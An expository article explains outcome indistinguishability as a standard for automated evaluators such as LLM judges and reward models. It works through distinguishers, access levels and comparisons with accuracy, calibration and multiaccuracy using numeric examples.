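# Outcome indistinguishability as a standard for automated evaluators

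## Automated evaluators, human verdicts and the usual measures of quality

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for programs that assign probabilities to yes-or-no outcomes. A program meets it when no observer in a stated class can distinguish the outcomes that occurred from outcomes drawn at random using the program's probabilities. Dwork, Kim and colleagues introduced the standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) for predictions such as whether a patient will be alive five years after a cancer diagnosis, whether a borrower will repay on schedule, or whether it will rain tomorrow. It applies equally to automated evaluators, which are programs that predict human judgments, such as whether a person would approve a chatbot's answer. These evaluators now do a good deal of the grading that people used to do.

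Many automated evaluators are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots. A user gives the model a question and asks it either to grade one answer or to pick the better of two. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on language models and human rights, describes LLM judges as a scalable alternative to human annotation. The motive for using them is mostly cost. RAND, the American research organisation, says the constraint on testing language models at scale is that expert grading is expensive and slow. It adds that older automatic metrics fail on open-ended tasks scored against a rubric.

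Automated judges have replaced people on some benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, lists a 2026 test called GDPval-AA v2.1, in which language models carry out 220 knowledge-work tasks and hand in files. A panel of automated judges compares the results in pairs, and the wins and losses are converted into a chess-style rating. The tasks come from a collection whose makers had human professionals compare files without knowing who or what had produced each one.

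Developers also use evaluators called reward models to train other models. They train a reward model on human preferences, then use its scores to make high-scoring answers from another model more likely. A flaw in a reward model therefore ends up in the behaviour of the model it trains, whereas a flaw in a benchmark judge distorts a ranking. *CDRRM* (2026), which concerns reward models built around written rubrics, lists the known weaknesses of LLM judges: they react to an answer's position and length, and they can grade the same answer differently on a second try.

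Developers usually justify replacing human raters with automated judges by citing an agreement figure, such as how often the judge and humans give the same verdict. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calls current practice ad hoc and proposes a design in which the LLM rates every item and humans rate a subsample. Whether agreement is the right thing to measure is a separate question, and answering it requires some precise definitions.

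### Items, scores and verdicts

An item is the thing being judged, such as an answer, a claim, or a legal or medical case. An evaluator gives each item x a score p(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a human rater would approve the item. The human verdict y is 1 if a rater approved the item and 0 if not. Verdicts count as ground truth here. Raters can be wrong, but that is a separate problem from predicting their verdicts. Side-by-side comparisons fit the same scheme if the item is the pair of answers and y = 1 means the rater preferred the one on the left.

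A drawn verdict is a yes or no that a computer samples from the score, so a score of 0.7 gives a "yes" 70% of the time. Rounding 0.7 up to a "yes" would lose information. Suppose humans approve 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones, and an evaluator scores every short answer 0.7 and every long answer 0.3. Rounding would approve all the short answers and none of the long ones, while drawn verdicts would approve about 70% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones, as the humans did.

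### Accuracy, squared error, log loss, calibration

Four measures of quality are in common use. In the formulas below, "average" means the average over all items that have a human verdict.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the evaluator's yes-or-no decision d(x), normally "yes" when the score is above one half, matches the human verdict:

accuracy = average of 1[d(x) = y], where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise

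Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the score and the verdict:

squared error = average of (p(x) − y)²

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the evaluator had placed on the verdict the human then gave:

log loss = average of −[y · ln p(x) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p(x))]

Calibration holds when, among the items with score v, a share v receives a positive human verdict, for every score v that occurs:

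Pr[y = 1 | p(x) = v] = v

The evaluator that gives short answers 0.7 and long answers 0.3 is exactly calibrated, with an accuracy of 70%, a squared error of 0.21 and a log loss of about 0.61. Squared error and log loss differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A score of 0.99 followed by a "no" gives a squared error of just under 1 and a log loss of 4.6, and the log loss grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

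On its own, a squared error of 0.21 could reflect either a poor evaluator or unpredictable raters. A perfect squared error is 0, but no evaluator given only the length of an answer can get below 0.21 on this population. An evaluator given the full text might do much better, or it might not, if the raters' disagreements are unrelated to the text.

Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who ignores the weather and announces 50% every evening is calibrated. A forecaster who always correctly announces 0% or 100% is also calibrated. If it rains only on odd-numbered days, the first forecaster's failure is visible on those days alone, because he announced 50% for each of them and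 it rained every time. Dawid therefore sets a stricter requirement, that forecasts match frequencies on every subset of days that can be picked out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

### The probability of a single case

All four measures compare scores with verdicts. It is hard to say what the true probability of approval would be for a single case, if there is such a thing, although comparing the score with it would seem more direct.

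The outcome being predicted, such as whether a patient survives five years or a rater approves an answer, is observed only once. Dawid discusses a calculation from the debate over scores that predict violent reoffending, in which a card player wins each deal with probability 75%. Over 10,000 deals, a standard formula puts his win rate between 74% and 76%. Critics of the scores applied the same formula to a single deal and got an interval from 12% to 99%, which they took to show how little one can know about an individual. Dawid replies that the success rate on one deal can only be 0% or 100%, and that no interval usefully describes such a quantity.

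The usual solution is to use a frequency from a group. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. According to Dawid, the figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which said that people with a certain kind of mutation had risks of "up to 87%". That leaves open whether it was her own risk. Dawid raises the same problem with the chance that an invented man, Sam, will die within the next 12 months. An insurer can look up people who match Sam in age, sex and smoking habits and take their death rate. If the insurer also matches on diet and exercise, the rate changes. The rate need not settle as more characteristics are added, and there is little hope of checking, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Philosophers and statisticians call this the problem of the reference class.

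Dwork and colleagues point out that modern data make the problem worse. When a program was given only a patient's age and the shape of a tumour, patients fell into a few types, and a score could mean the survival rate for a type. A program given a whole genome, or a borrower's browsing history, has a different description for every person. Free text has the same problem, because two chatbot answers of more than a few words are almost never identical.

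A second rater can judge the same answer, so human approval can be repeated in a way that death and rain cannot. This is of limited help, because the probability of approval can still be defined in more than one way. In Dawid's example, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam, and his risk of failing can be estimated from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. Both methods are reasonable, but they typically give different answers. Similarly, the probability of approval could be the share of raters who would approve this answer, or the share of similar answers that this rater approves. With only one or three verdicts per item, the observed share of approvals is also a very rough estimate of the share of all raters who would approve.

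One can also start from individual cases, suppose that each has its own probability, and ask how these probabilities relate to what people observe in groups. Imrey and Dawid (2015) give the basic relation in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*: a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks, whether or not anyone can observe them.

R(G) = average of R(i) over the members i of group G

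Very different individual probabilities can have the same average. If 70% of short answers win approval, each may have had a 0.7 chance, or seven in ten may have been certain to win approval and the other three certain to fail. Unless some feature of the answers separates the seven from the three, a list of verdicts looks the same either way. Dwork and colleagues describe this with an imaginary party called Nature, which assigns each case a probability and then draws the outcome from it. No one can tell from the outcomes whether Nature uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, which would settle everything in advance.

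Dawid proves that if two forecasters work from the same information, and each is calibrated on every subset that this information allows one to select, their forecasts converge as the sequence of cases goes on. Group frequencies therefore nearly determine the individual probabilities, but only in the long run. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of cases would not break the calibration condition, so the condition doesn't determine the probability in any particular case, and no forecasting method is guaranteed in advance to meet it. The result also depends on the information used. Forecasters who also know the wind speed and past temperatures will arrive at different probabilities, which can be just as valid.

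Dawid concludes that nobody should grade his forecasts by their distance from the "objective" individual risks, partly because nobody knows those values and partly because, in his words, "there are no such things!" Someone who believes such risks exist can still accept his practical advice to test forecasts against outcomes. Dwork and colleagues test forecasts this way. They use Nature's probabilities in their mathematics but take no position on whether the world is random. They turned to cryptography for the remaining question of which tests a set of scores should have to pass.

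### Indistinguishability for an observer of limited means

Cryptographers had met a similar difficulty when they tried to say what makes an encryption secure. An encrypted message contains the original, and an eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed to call an encryption secure if no efficient procedure can tell apart the encryptions of any two messages of equal length. The same idea gives a definition of randomness, which Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, explains with a game. Alice flips a coin and Bob has to guess the result before it lands. He wins half the time if he guesses before the flip, and still only half the time if he guesses while the coin is spinning, even though its motion has already determined the result. Precise measuring equipment does not help him if he cannot process the readings before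 the coin lands. If a computer connected to the equipment solves the equations of motion for him, he might win far more often, even though the coin behaves the same way.

The formal version needs a distinguisher, a procedure D that receives a sample and outputs 0 or 1. Let X and Y be two sources of samples. The gap that D achieves between them is

| Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1] |

The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if this gap is negligible for every efficient D. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows at most polynomially in n, a parameter that governs the length of the samples. "Negligible" means that the gap eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in n. The gap depends only on how much more often D outputs 1 on one source than on the other, so an output of 1 does not mean that the sample has passed a test. For example, a procedure that always outputs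 1 has a gap of zero and does not distinguish the sources.

Sources can meet this definition and still be very different. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one. If it turns 100 random bits into 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible outputs, so a truly random 200-bit string has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being one the generator could have made. An observer with unlimited time could list everything the generator can produce, check whether a given string is on the list, and almost never be wrong. As seeds get longer, the list becomes too long for any efficient observer to go through, and the generator counts as pseudorandom if no efficient observer can tell its output from truly random strings by some other method. Goldreich notes that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are functions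 that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Dwork and colleagues apply the idea to prediction with a simple example. Nature assigns probability 1 to half of all individuals and probability 0 to the other half, and no efficient observer can guess which half an individual belongs to noticeably better than chance. A predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to everybody is then off by 1/2 for every individual. But no efficient observer would notice if Nature instead decided each outcome by flipping a fair coin, so for such observers the predictor is as good a model as they can have.

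The raters' verdicts on chatbot answers could be wholly or partly like that, and the people who use an evaluator would have no way of knowing. They have the items, the scores and one or a few human verdicts on each item, but not the true probability of approval. What should they require of the scores?

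## The definition and its four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues judge scores by the verdicts they generate. Draw an item x at random from a population of items, and attach to it either the human verdict y or a drawn verdict ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x). Then give the pair to a distinguisher D, which outputs 0 or 1. For a class 𝒟 of distinguishers and a tolerance ε above 0, the evaluator p is (𝒟, ε)-outcome indistinguishable if

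| Pr[D(x, y) = 1] − Pr[D(x, ỹ) = 1] | ≤ ε for every D in 𝒟

The left-hand side is D's distinguishing advantage. The condition means that every distinguisher in the class outputs 1 about as often when the verdicts come from people as when they come from the evaluator's scores. The items come from the same population in both cases, so a distinguisher can succeed only by finding a difference in how the verdicts relate to the items. It may use its own randomness, as *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) makes explicit.

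At least one set of scores always meets the condition. If p*(x) is the true probability that a human verdict on x is positive, then scores equal to p*(x) give every distinguisher an advantage of zero. Other scores may also meet the condition, and how many do depends on the class of distinguishers.

### A constant evaluator

In the earlier example, humans approve 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones. If half the answers are short and half are long, humans approve half of all answers. An evaluator that scores every answer 0.5 matches this overall rate, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 on every approved answer has no advantage against it.

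Now suppose the distinguisher outputs 1 only if the answer is long and approved. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on human verdicts and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on verdicts drawn from the constant evaluator, so the advantage is 0.10. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on approved short answers and rejected long ones does so with probability 0.70 on human verdicts and 0.50 on the evaluator's, which raises the advantage to 0.20. No distinguisher that sees only an answer's length and a single verdict can do better, because the advantage cannot exceed the average gap between the score and the true approval rate.

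Whether the constant evaluator is outcome indistinguishable depends on the class of distinguishers, the tolerance ε and the population. If the class contains only the "approved" distinguisher, the evaluator passes at any ε. If the class also contains "long and approved", the evaluator passes at ε = 0.10 but fails at ε = 0.05.

An advantage depends on the population because it is measured over all items. Suppose only one answer in ten is long. The distinguisher "long and approved" then outputs 1 with probability 0.03 on human verdicts and 0.05 on drawn ones, so its advantage falls to 0.02, although the evaluator is exactly as wrong about long answers as before. The evaluator's overall approval rate is now wrong too, since humans approve 66% of this population and the evaluator approves half. More generally, if a group makes up 1% of the items, a distinguisher that outputs 1 only inside that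 group has an advantage of at most 0.01, even if the evaluator is completely wrong about the group.

In practice, the class of distinguishers has to be limited, for example to decision trees or neural networks up to a certain size. Dwork and colleagues consider the alternative of including one distinguisher for every possible set of items, which outputs 1 if the item is in the set and the verdict is positive. Only scores close to the true probabilities pass against that class. But most of those sets have no short description, so no efficient procedure could check whether an item belongs to them. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) add in *Beyond Bernoulli* that, without assumptions about Nature, no limited sample of outcomes contains enough information to learn such scores.

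### What the distinguisher may see

The definition so far gives the distinguisher an item and a verdict. Dwork and colleagues also consider distinguishers that can inspect the evaluator. They illustrate the possibilities with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that either occurred or were drawn from the program's probabilities, and the program meets the standard if the board cannot tell which.

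| Level | What the medical board receives | What the distinguisher works with |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Files with outcomes | x and a verdict |
| Sample access | Files with outcomes, and the prediction for each patient in them | x, a verdict and p(x) |
| Oracle access | Files with outcomes, and predictions for any other patient it asks about | x, a verdict and queries to p |
| Code access | Files with outcomes, and the program itself | x, a verdict and the code of p |

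Each level includes the ones above it in the table, because a distinguisher can ignore a score it receives, obtain p(x) with one query, or answer its own queries by running the code.

At the no-access level, someone auditing an LLM judge sees answers with verdicts but never the scores. This is enough to catch the constant evaluator, but not one that scrambles the text of each answer by a complicated rule and uses the result to assign scores of 0 and 1, so that 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones get a 1. The verdicts drawn from those scores have the right frequencies for both lengths. If human verdicts are unrelated to the scrambling rule and the auditor can't work the rule out, she can't distinguish the evaluator's verdicts from human ones.

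With sample access she sees the score next to each verdict, and the scrambling evaluator fails. The verdicts drawn from its scores always agree with them. Human verdicts contradict the scores on 30% of the short answers that scored 1 and 70% of the short answers that scored 0, with the two percentages swapped for long answers. Overall, human verdicts and scores disagree on 42% of the population, so a distinguisher that outputs 1 whenever they disagree has an advantage of 0.42. At this level, outcome indistinguishability becomes equivalent, in a sense that needs some care, to multicalibration, which is calibration inside many groups at once.

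Oracle access allows the auditor to submit any item she likes. Suppose the items are proofs and parts of proofs, and humans approve one exactly when every step in it is valid. The auditor doesn't have time to check a thousand-step proof, but she can split it in half, get the evaluator's score for each half, and check whether the verdict on the whole proof is consistent with those scores. If the scores for the halves are correct, human verdicts will always be consistent with them, while drawn verdicts will be only if the score for the whole proof is also correct. Other auditors can check the scores for the halves in the same way, using quarters, and so on down to single steps that anyone can check. With sample access, the auditor would have only the score for the whole proof and nothing to compare it with.

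The queries help here because she chooses them after seeing the proof. Dwork and colleagues show that queries made in advance add essentially nothing to sample access. They borrow the "lunchtime attack", in which an intruder can use a machine only while its owner is away. The auditor may query the evaluator as much as she likes beforehand and keep t bits of notes, but must then judge each item from its score and her notes. There are only 2ᵗ possible sets of notes, and each can be built into its own sample-access distinguisher. One of these distinguishers behaves exactly like the auditor, so an evaluator that passes against all of them also passes against her.

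The level is strictly more demanding when an auditor can choose her queries after seeing the item, given plausible assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Dwork and colleagues draw the political conclusion that if courts are going to use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the program, because a file of its past predictions supports much weaker checks. The same argument applies to LLM judges. Outsiders get sample access when a company publishes its judge's scores on a benchmark, and oracle access when it lets them submit their own answers.

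Code access gives the distinguishers the evaluator's program, which for an LLM judge would mean the model's weights and the instructions it runs with. A larger evaluator takes longer to run on even one item, so the distinguishers have to be allowed to grow with the length of its code. They can then be larger than the evaluator they examine, whereas in this field the imitation is normally larger than the observers it has to fool. Dwork and Tankala (2025) point out in *Supersimulators* that the 2021 construction had already produced imitations that fool larger distinguishers, without drawing attention to them. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) proves the result again and gives another construction.

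### Tests and distinguishers

Writers on cryptography often use "test" and "distinguisher" interchangeably, although a distinguisher's 1 is not a pass. Dwork and colleagues keep the two apart.

Tests in this sense come from the study of forecasting. A test takes a history of forecasts and outcomes and passes or fails it. Calibration is the standard example. A reasonable test should almost always pass an honest history, one in which each outcome had the probability that the forecast gave it. Otherwise a failure would be no evidence against the forecaster. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that for any test there is a way of forecasting that doesn't have to match the actual probabilities, yet passes at least as often as honest forecasts would in the hypothetical world where they pass least often.

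By comparison, a distinguisher that Dwork and colleagues describe estimates how often the outcome is positive in each of two groups. It outputs 0 with a probability equal to the difference between the two rates, and otherwise outputs 1. Suppose the groups are the short and long answers of the worked population, and the distinguisher has enough verdicts to estimate both rates well. Humans approve 70% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones, so on human verdicts it outputs 1 with probability 0.6. On the constant evaluator's verdicts the rates are equal, so it outputs 1 almost every time.

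If this were used as a test of equal treatment, the constant evaluator would get a perfect score. As a distinguisher, this has an advantage of 0.4 and shows that the constant evaluator has missed a real difference in what people approve. Sandroni's guarantee would guarantee nothing here, because the honest history never passes in a world where people approve every short answer and no long one.

### Why not compare the scores with the true probabilities?

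Outcome indistinguishability compares verdicts with verdicts. Dwork and colleagues also define a condition that compares the scores directly with Nature's probabilities, which they call prediction indistinguishability, mainly to explain why they don't use it. The verdict is now the human one on both sides, and the distinguisher receives it together with either the true probability or the evaluator's score:

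| Pr[D(x, y, p*(x)) = 1] − Pr[D(x, y, p(x)) = 1] | ≤ ε

A simple distinguisher makes this condition almost impossible to meet. It outputs 0 with probability equal to the absolute difference between the verdict and the number next to it, and outputs 1 otherwise. Suppose each answer's text determines the verdict, so that every true probability is 0 or 1. When the distinguisher receives the true probability, that number equals the verdict, so the output is always 1. When it receives the evaluator's score, it outputs 0 with probability equal to the average distance between score and truth. Its advantage equals that average distance, so the evaluator passes at ε only if its scores are within ε of the truth on average.

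The two conditions differ widely in the population where no efficient observer can tell those certain to succeed from those certain to fail. A score of 1/2 for everybody is outcome indistinguishable there, but this distinguisher, which needs one subtraction and a coin flip, has an advantage of 1/2 against that score.

Dwork and colleagues extend the argument to true probabilities that are only nearly 0 or 1. If the true probabilities lie within τ, on average, of a function that takes only those two values, then the scores must lie within 4τ + ε of the true probabilities. The bound becomes useless when the true probabilities are in the middle of the range. If all of them are 1/2, the distinguisher outputs 1 half the time whatever the scores are. But an even simpler distinguisher works in that case by checking whether the number it received is 1/2.

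A standard that requires scores close to the true probabilities can be impossible to meet in practice. If verdicts were a completely random function of the text, an evaluator would need to have seen the verdict on nearly every item. If they came from a pseudorandom function, which has a short description but looks random to every efficient observer, the information needed to predict them would exist, but no efficient method could extract it. Nobody could check whether an evaluator met the standard anyway, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

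The two conditions nearly coincide for one family of distinguishers, those that check only whether the verdicts look like draws from the attached numbers. When the verdicts really are such draws, these distinguishers output 1 at practically the same rate whatever the numbers are. The forecasters' tests all belong to this family, because honest histories almost always pass them. Such a distinguisher can't separate human verdicts with true probabilities attached from drawn verdicts with scores attached, since both are honest histories. Comparing either one with human verdicts with scores attached therefore gives nearly the same result. Dwork and colleagues show that passing one comparison at ε means passing the other at 3ε.

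### Many items at once

The basic definition gives the distinguisher one verdict, but comparing two approval rates requires many. The condition has the same form for m independently drawn items. The distinguisher receives either m human verdicts or m verdicts drawn from the evaluator's predictions, and its output may depend on all of them together.

An evaluator that is hard to distinguish from humans by a single verdict can be easy to distinguish when many verdicts are considered together. In a sample of 400 items from the worked population, human verdicts give about 60 long, approved answers and the constant evaluator gives about 100. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when this count is above 80 is almost never wrong, although the same feature gave an advantage of only 0.10 on one item. A small ε limits how much an auditor can learn from a single verdict, but an auditor with a few hundred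 verdicts can often do far better.

Dwork and colleagues show that if every distinguisher of a certain size has an advantage of at most ε/m on one item, then every distinguisher of that size has an advantage of at most ε on m items. The proof starts with m human verdicts and replaces them with drawn verdicts one at a time. If the whole change produces an advantage above ε, the average replacement must account for more than ε/m of it. A single-item distinguisher can exploit this by choosing a position at random, putting its own item there, and filling the other positions itself. Filling them requires a stock of human verdicts and the ability to query the evaluator, which is why they state the rule for oracle access. By this rule, keeping every 400-item distinguisher's advantage below 0.10 takes a single-item tolerance of 0.00025.

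### Verdicts other than yes and no

Raters often give a grade from 1 to 5, or choose among several labels. A single probability no longer says how to draw a verdict, and *Beyond Bernoulli* works out what to put in its place. (A Bernoulli variable is one that takes only the values 0 and 1.)

The most direct extension is for the evaluator to output a full probability distribution over grades for each item. Drawn verdicts come from that distribution, and the definition otherwise stays the same. Dwork and colleagues call this generative outcome indistinguishability. In a simpler version, the evaluator outputs only a few parameters, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. This version can fail even with the best choice of parameters. If raters either love an answer or hate it, their grades cluster at 1 and 5. No bell curve can reproduce that pattern, so a distinguisher that counts middling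 grades will always find too many.

Many evaluators predict only an average grade, which is compatible with many distributions. One option is to accept the averages if a single choice of distributions with those averages passes every distinguisher in the class. A weaker option allows a different choice for each distinguisher. Dwork and colleagues show the difference with a small example. Suppose grades run from 0 to 1, and raters never go above 0.5 and give 0.25 or less half of the time. Their average can't exceed 0.375, but the evaluator predicts 0.5. A distinguisher that checks for grades up to 0.5 detects no difference if every drawn grade is exactly 0.5. One that checks for grades up to 0.25 detects no difference if the drawn grades are 0 and 1 in equal numbers. No distribution with an average of 0.5 passes both, so only the stricter option catches the mistake.

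The weakest version in the paper restricts the distinguishers to responding to the grades only through the predicted statistic. For averages and some other statistics, this version is equivalent to a form of multicalibration. According to *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025), the resources needed for full multicalibration necessarily grow exponentially with the number of possible verdicts, while weaker guarantees of the same family avoid this growth.

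Later papers modify the definition. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses a version for several categories to test classifiers on fresh data. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a paper on AI debate, lets the distinguisher output any number between −1 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

Goldreich, commenting on Dwork and colleagues, simplifies the definition further by setting aside the question of individual probabilities. Two random pairs, (X, Y) and (X, Y′), are outcome indistinguishable if every distinguisher in the class outputs 1 about equally often on both. Y can be a string of any length, so a yes-or-no outcome is a one-bit string. If a rater answers three yes-or-no questions about each item, there are eight possible response patterns, and an evaluator has to supply seven probabilities per item (the eighth is fixed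 because they sum to 1).

On this reading, the basic definition is ordinary computational indistinguishability applied to a special kind of pair. The access levels are new because they give the distinguisher extra information about one of the two sources. In the basic version, neither source has to be a program, so one could also ask whether two panels of human raters are outcome indistinguishable on the same set of answers.

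### When Nature is a human rater

In the medical example, Nature determines whether a patient lives. For an evaluator of chatbot answers, the human raters who gave the verdicts take the place of Nature, and the standard compares the evaluator with them. Whether an answer is true or useful matters only to the extent that it affects what raters approve.

An evaluator can therefore fail because it is right where human raters are wrong. Suppose that one answer in ten cites a source that doesn't exist, and that raters, who seldom check sources, approve 60% of these answers. An evaluator that checks sources scores them all 0. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when an answer cites an invented source and the verdict is approval will do so with probability 0.06 on human verdicts and 0 on verdicts drawn from the evaluator's scores. The difference exceeds ε = 0.05, so the evaluator fails. To pass at that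 tolerance, it would have to give these answers an average score of at least 0.1, and a smaller ε would raise that minimum toward the raters' approval rate of 0.6. How often human verdicts are wrong or disputed is a separate empirical question.

A claim of outcome indistinguishability has to specify who gave the verdicts as well as which items they judged. If a random member of a panel judges each answer, p*(x) is the share of that panel who would approve it. Medical students and practising doctors may approve different answers, so an evaluator that matches one group may not match the other.

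A second verdict on each item can reveal whether the items in a group are all uncertain or a mixture of clear cases, which single verdicts can't. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show this with X-rays that a program can't tell apart, so it gives each a 50% chance of needing a cast. Two doctors who read the same scan independently will disagree half of the time if the scans are all ambiguous, but never if each scan is clear.

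In the worked population, an evaluator that scores short answers 0.7 and long ones 0.3 passes against every distinguisher that receives only the answer's length and one verdict. But suppose the raters all agree, so each answer is certain to be approved or certain to fail. Two verdicts drawn from the evaluator's scores then differ on 42% of the answers (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while two human verdicts never differ. A distinguisher that receives both verdicts on an item and outputs 1 when they differ therefore has an advantage of 0.42.

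## How it differs from accuracy, calibration and multicalibration

Accuracy, calibration and outcome indistinguishability can rank the same evaluators differently. The table shows this for the population in the worked example, where humans approve 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones. It compares three evaluators that use only an answer's length. The last column gives the largest advantage available to a distinguisher that sees only the length and one verdict.

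| Evaluator | Score for short / long | Calibrated | Accuracy after rounding | Drawn verdicts that match the human's | Squared error | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 / 0.5 | yes | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 1 / 0 | no | 70% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Graded | 0.7 / 0.3 | yes | 70% | 58% | 0.21 | 0 |

The constant evaluator gives every item a score of 0.5, and it is calibrated because humans approve half of the items. A distinguisher that looks at answer length can still tell its verdicts from human ones. Calibration pools all items with the same score, so an error about short answers can cancel an opposite error about long ones.

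The hard evaluator achieves the best accuracy possible from length alone, 70%, by predicting the majority verdict for each length. But a distinguisher that outputs 1 on approved long answers does so with probability 0.15 on human verdicts and never on verdicts drawn from the evaluator, which gives it an advantage of 0.15. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on approved short answers and rejected long ones has an advantage of 0.30. The hard evaluator is therefore 20 points more accurate than the constant one but easier to distinguish from human raters. It represents a 70% majority as unanimous, so a company that used it to estimate approval rates would conclude that people like every short answer and no long one. An LLM judge that returns only "yes" or "no" can have the same fault wherever raters disagree.

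An evaluator with good overall accuracy can also be badly wrong about one group. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* gives an example with loans. A minority makes up 10% of applicants, and 40% of its members would repay. A classifier that is right about 99% of the majority and rejects every minority applicant has an error rate of just under 5%. A distinguisher that outputs 1 on minority applicants who repay has an advantage of 0.04 against it, so the classifier fails outcome indistinguishability at any tolerance below 0.04. The same paper argues that a predictor with twice the average error can be the better choice if its errors do little harm. A self-driving car that misses leaves on the road is safer than one that misses parked vehicles, and the set of distinguishers can be chosen to test for vehicles.

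A distinguisher that sees only length has no advantage against the graded evaluator. Verdicts drawn from the evaluator's scores match the human's on only 58% of items (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while rounding the same scores gives 70%. The lower figure doesn't indicate a defect in the scores, because drawn verdicts are meant for examining scores, and rounding is better for deciding whether to approve or reject an answer. But if only rounded decisions were compared, the hard and graded evaluators would seem equally good.

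### Passing without being right

A short calculation shows how far an evaluator can be from the truth and still pass. For a distinguisher D that doesn't use randomness,

Pr[D(x, y) = 1] − Pr[D(x, ỹ) = 1] = average of (p*(x) − p(x)) · (D(x, 1) − D(x, 0))

The verdict affects D's output only on items where D responds differently to approval and rejection. On those items, switching from drawn to human verdicts changes the chance of approval by p*(x) − p(x), so the chance that D outputs 1 changes by that amount or its negative. D's advantage therefore can't exceed the average distance between score and true probability. A distinguisher reaches this limit if it outputs 1 on approvals where the score is too low and on rejections where the score is too high. The largest advantage equals the average distance if the class contains every possible distinguisher, but may be much smaller if the class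 is more limited.

Now suppose that humans approve all correct answers and reject all incorrect ones, but correctness is a hidden feature. If 70% of short answers and 30% of long ones are correct, the approval rates are the same as before, so a distinguisher given only length still has no advantage against the graded evaluator. But each answer's true probability of approval is now 0 or 1. The score of a short answer is off by 0.3 if the answer is correct and by 0.7 if it isn't, so the average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The average error for long answers is the same.

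A distinguisher that can check correctness outputs 1 when the verdict is right. It outputs 1 on every human verdict and on 58% of drawn ones, so its advantage is 0.42. No other distinguisher can do better, because 0.42 is also the average error.

An evaluator that checked correctness and scored correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0 would also pass against every distinguisher that sees only length. The standard doesn't separate it from the graded evaluator until the class of distinguishers includes one that can check correctness. Squared error does separate them (0 against 0.21), as does accuracy (100% against 70%), so it makes sense to report one of these measures alongside a claim of indistinguishability.

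The value of a pass depends on what the distinguishers can check. A program can check a sum, but perhaps no efficient program can check a long legal argument. If someone adds a better fact-checker to the class of distinguishers, an LLM judge that used to pass may fail, even though neither the judge nor the raters have changed.

### Multiaccuracy: distinguishers that don't see the score

Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multiaccuracy and multicalibration in 2018 as standards of fairness, to rule out predictors that are right about a population on average but wrong about some groups within it. Whoever applies the standards specifies a collection 𝒞 of groups. The groups may overlap and be very numerous, as long as an efficient procedure can decide whether an item belongs to each one.

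Multiaccuracy at tolerance α requires the average score in every group to be close to the human approval rate:

| average of p*(x) over S − average of p(x) over S | ≤ α for every group S in 𝒞

With short and long answers as the groups, the constant evaluator misses by 0.2 in each. The graded evaluator misses by nothing.

Dwork and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy and outcome indistinguishability without access to scores can each enforce the other. To get multiaccuracy from indistinguishability, they turn each group S into a distinguisher that outputs 1 when the item is in S and the verdict is approval. On human verdicts, this happens with probability Pr[S] times the approval rate in S. On drawn verdicts, it happens with probability Pr[S] times the average score in S. The advantage is the difference between the two, so

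error in S = advantage / Pr[S]

For the constant evaluator and long answers, the error within the group is 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20. If every group contains at least a share γ of the items, indistinguishability at tolerance αγ guarantees multiaccuracy at α. Smaller groups therefore require a smaller tolerance. For example, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 in a group that makes up 1% of the items requires a tolerance of 0.0005.

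For the other direction, take any distinguisher D that doesn't use randomness and form two groups from it:

S₁ = the items on which D outputs 1 if the verdict is approval

S₀ = the items on which D outputs 1 if the verdict is rejection

D outputs 1 exactly when an item in S₁ is approved or an item in S₀ is rejected. Replacing human verdicts with drawn ones changes the probability of the first case by Pr[S₁] times the error in S₁, and of the second by Pr[S₀] times the error in S₀. (The error in rejection rates has the same size as the error in approval rates.) The advantage is therefore at most the sum of the two errors, so multiaccuracy at ε/2 guarantees indistinguishability at ε.

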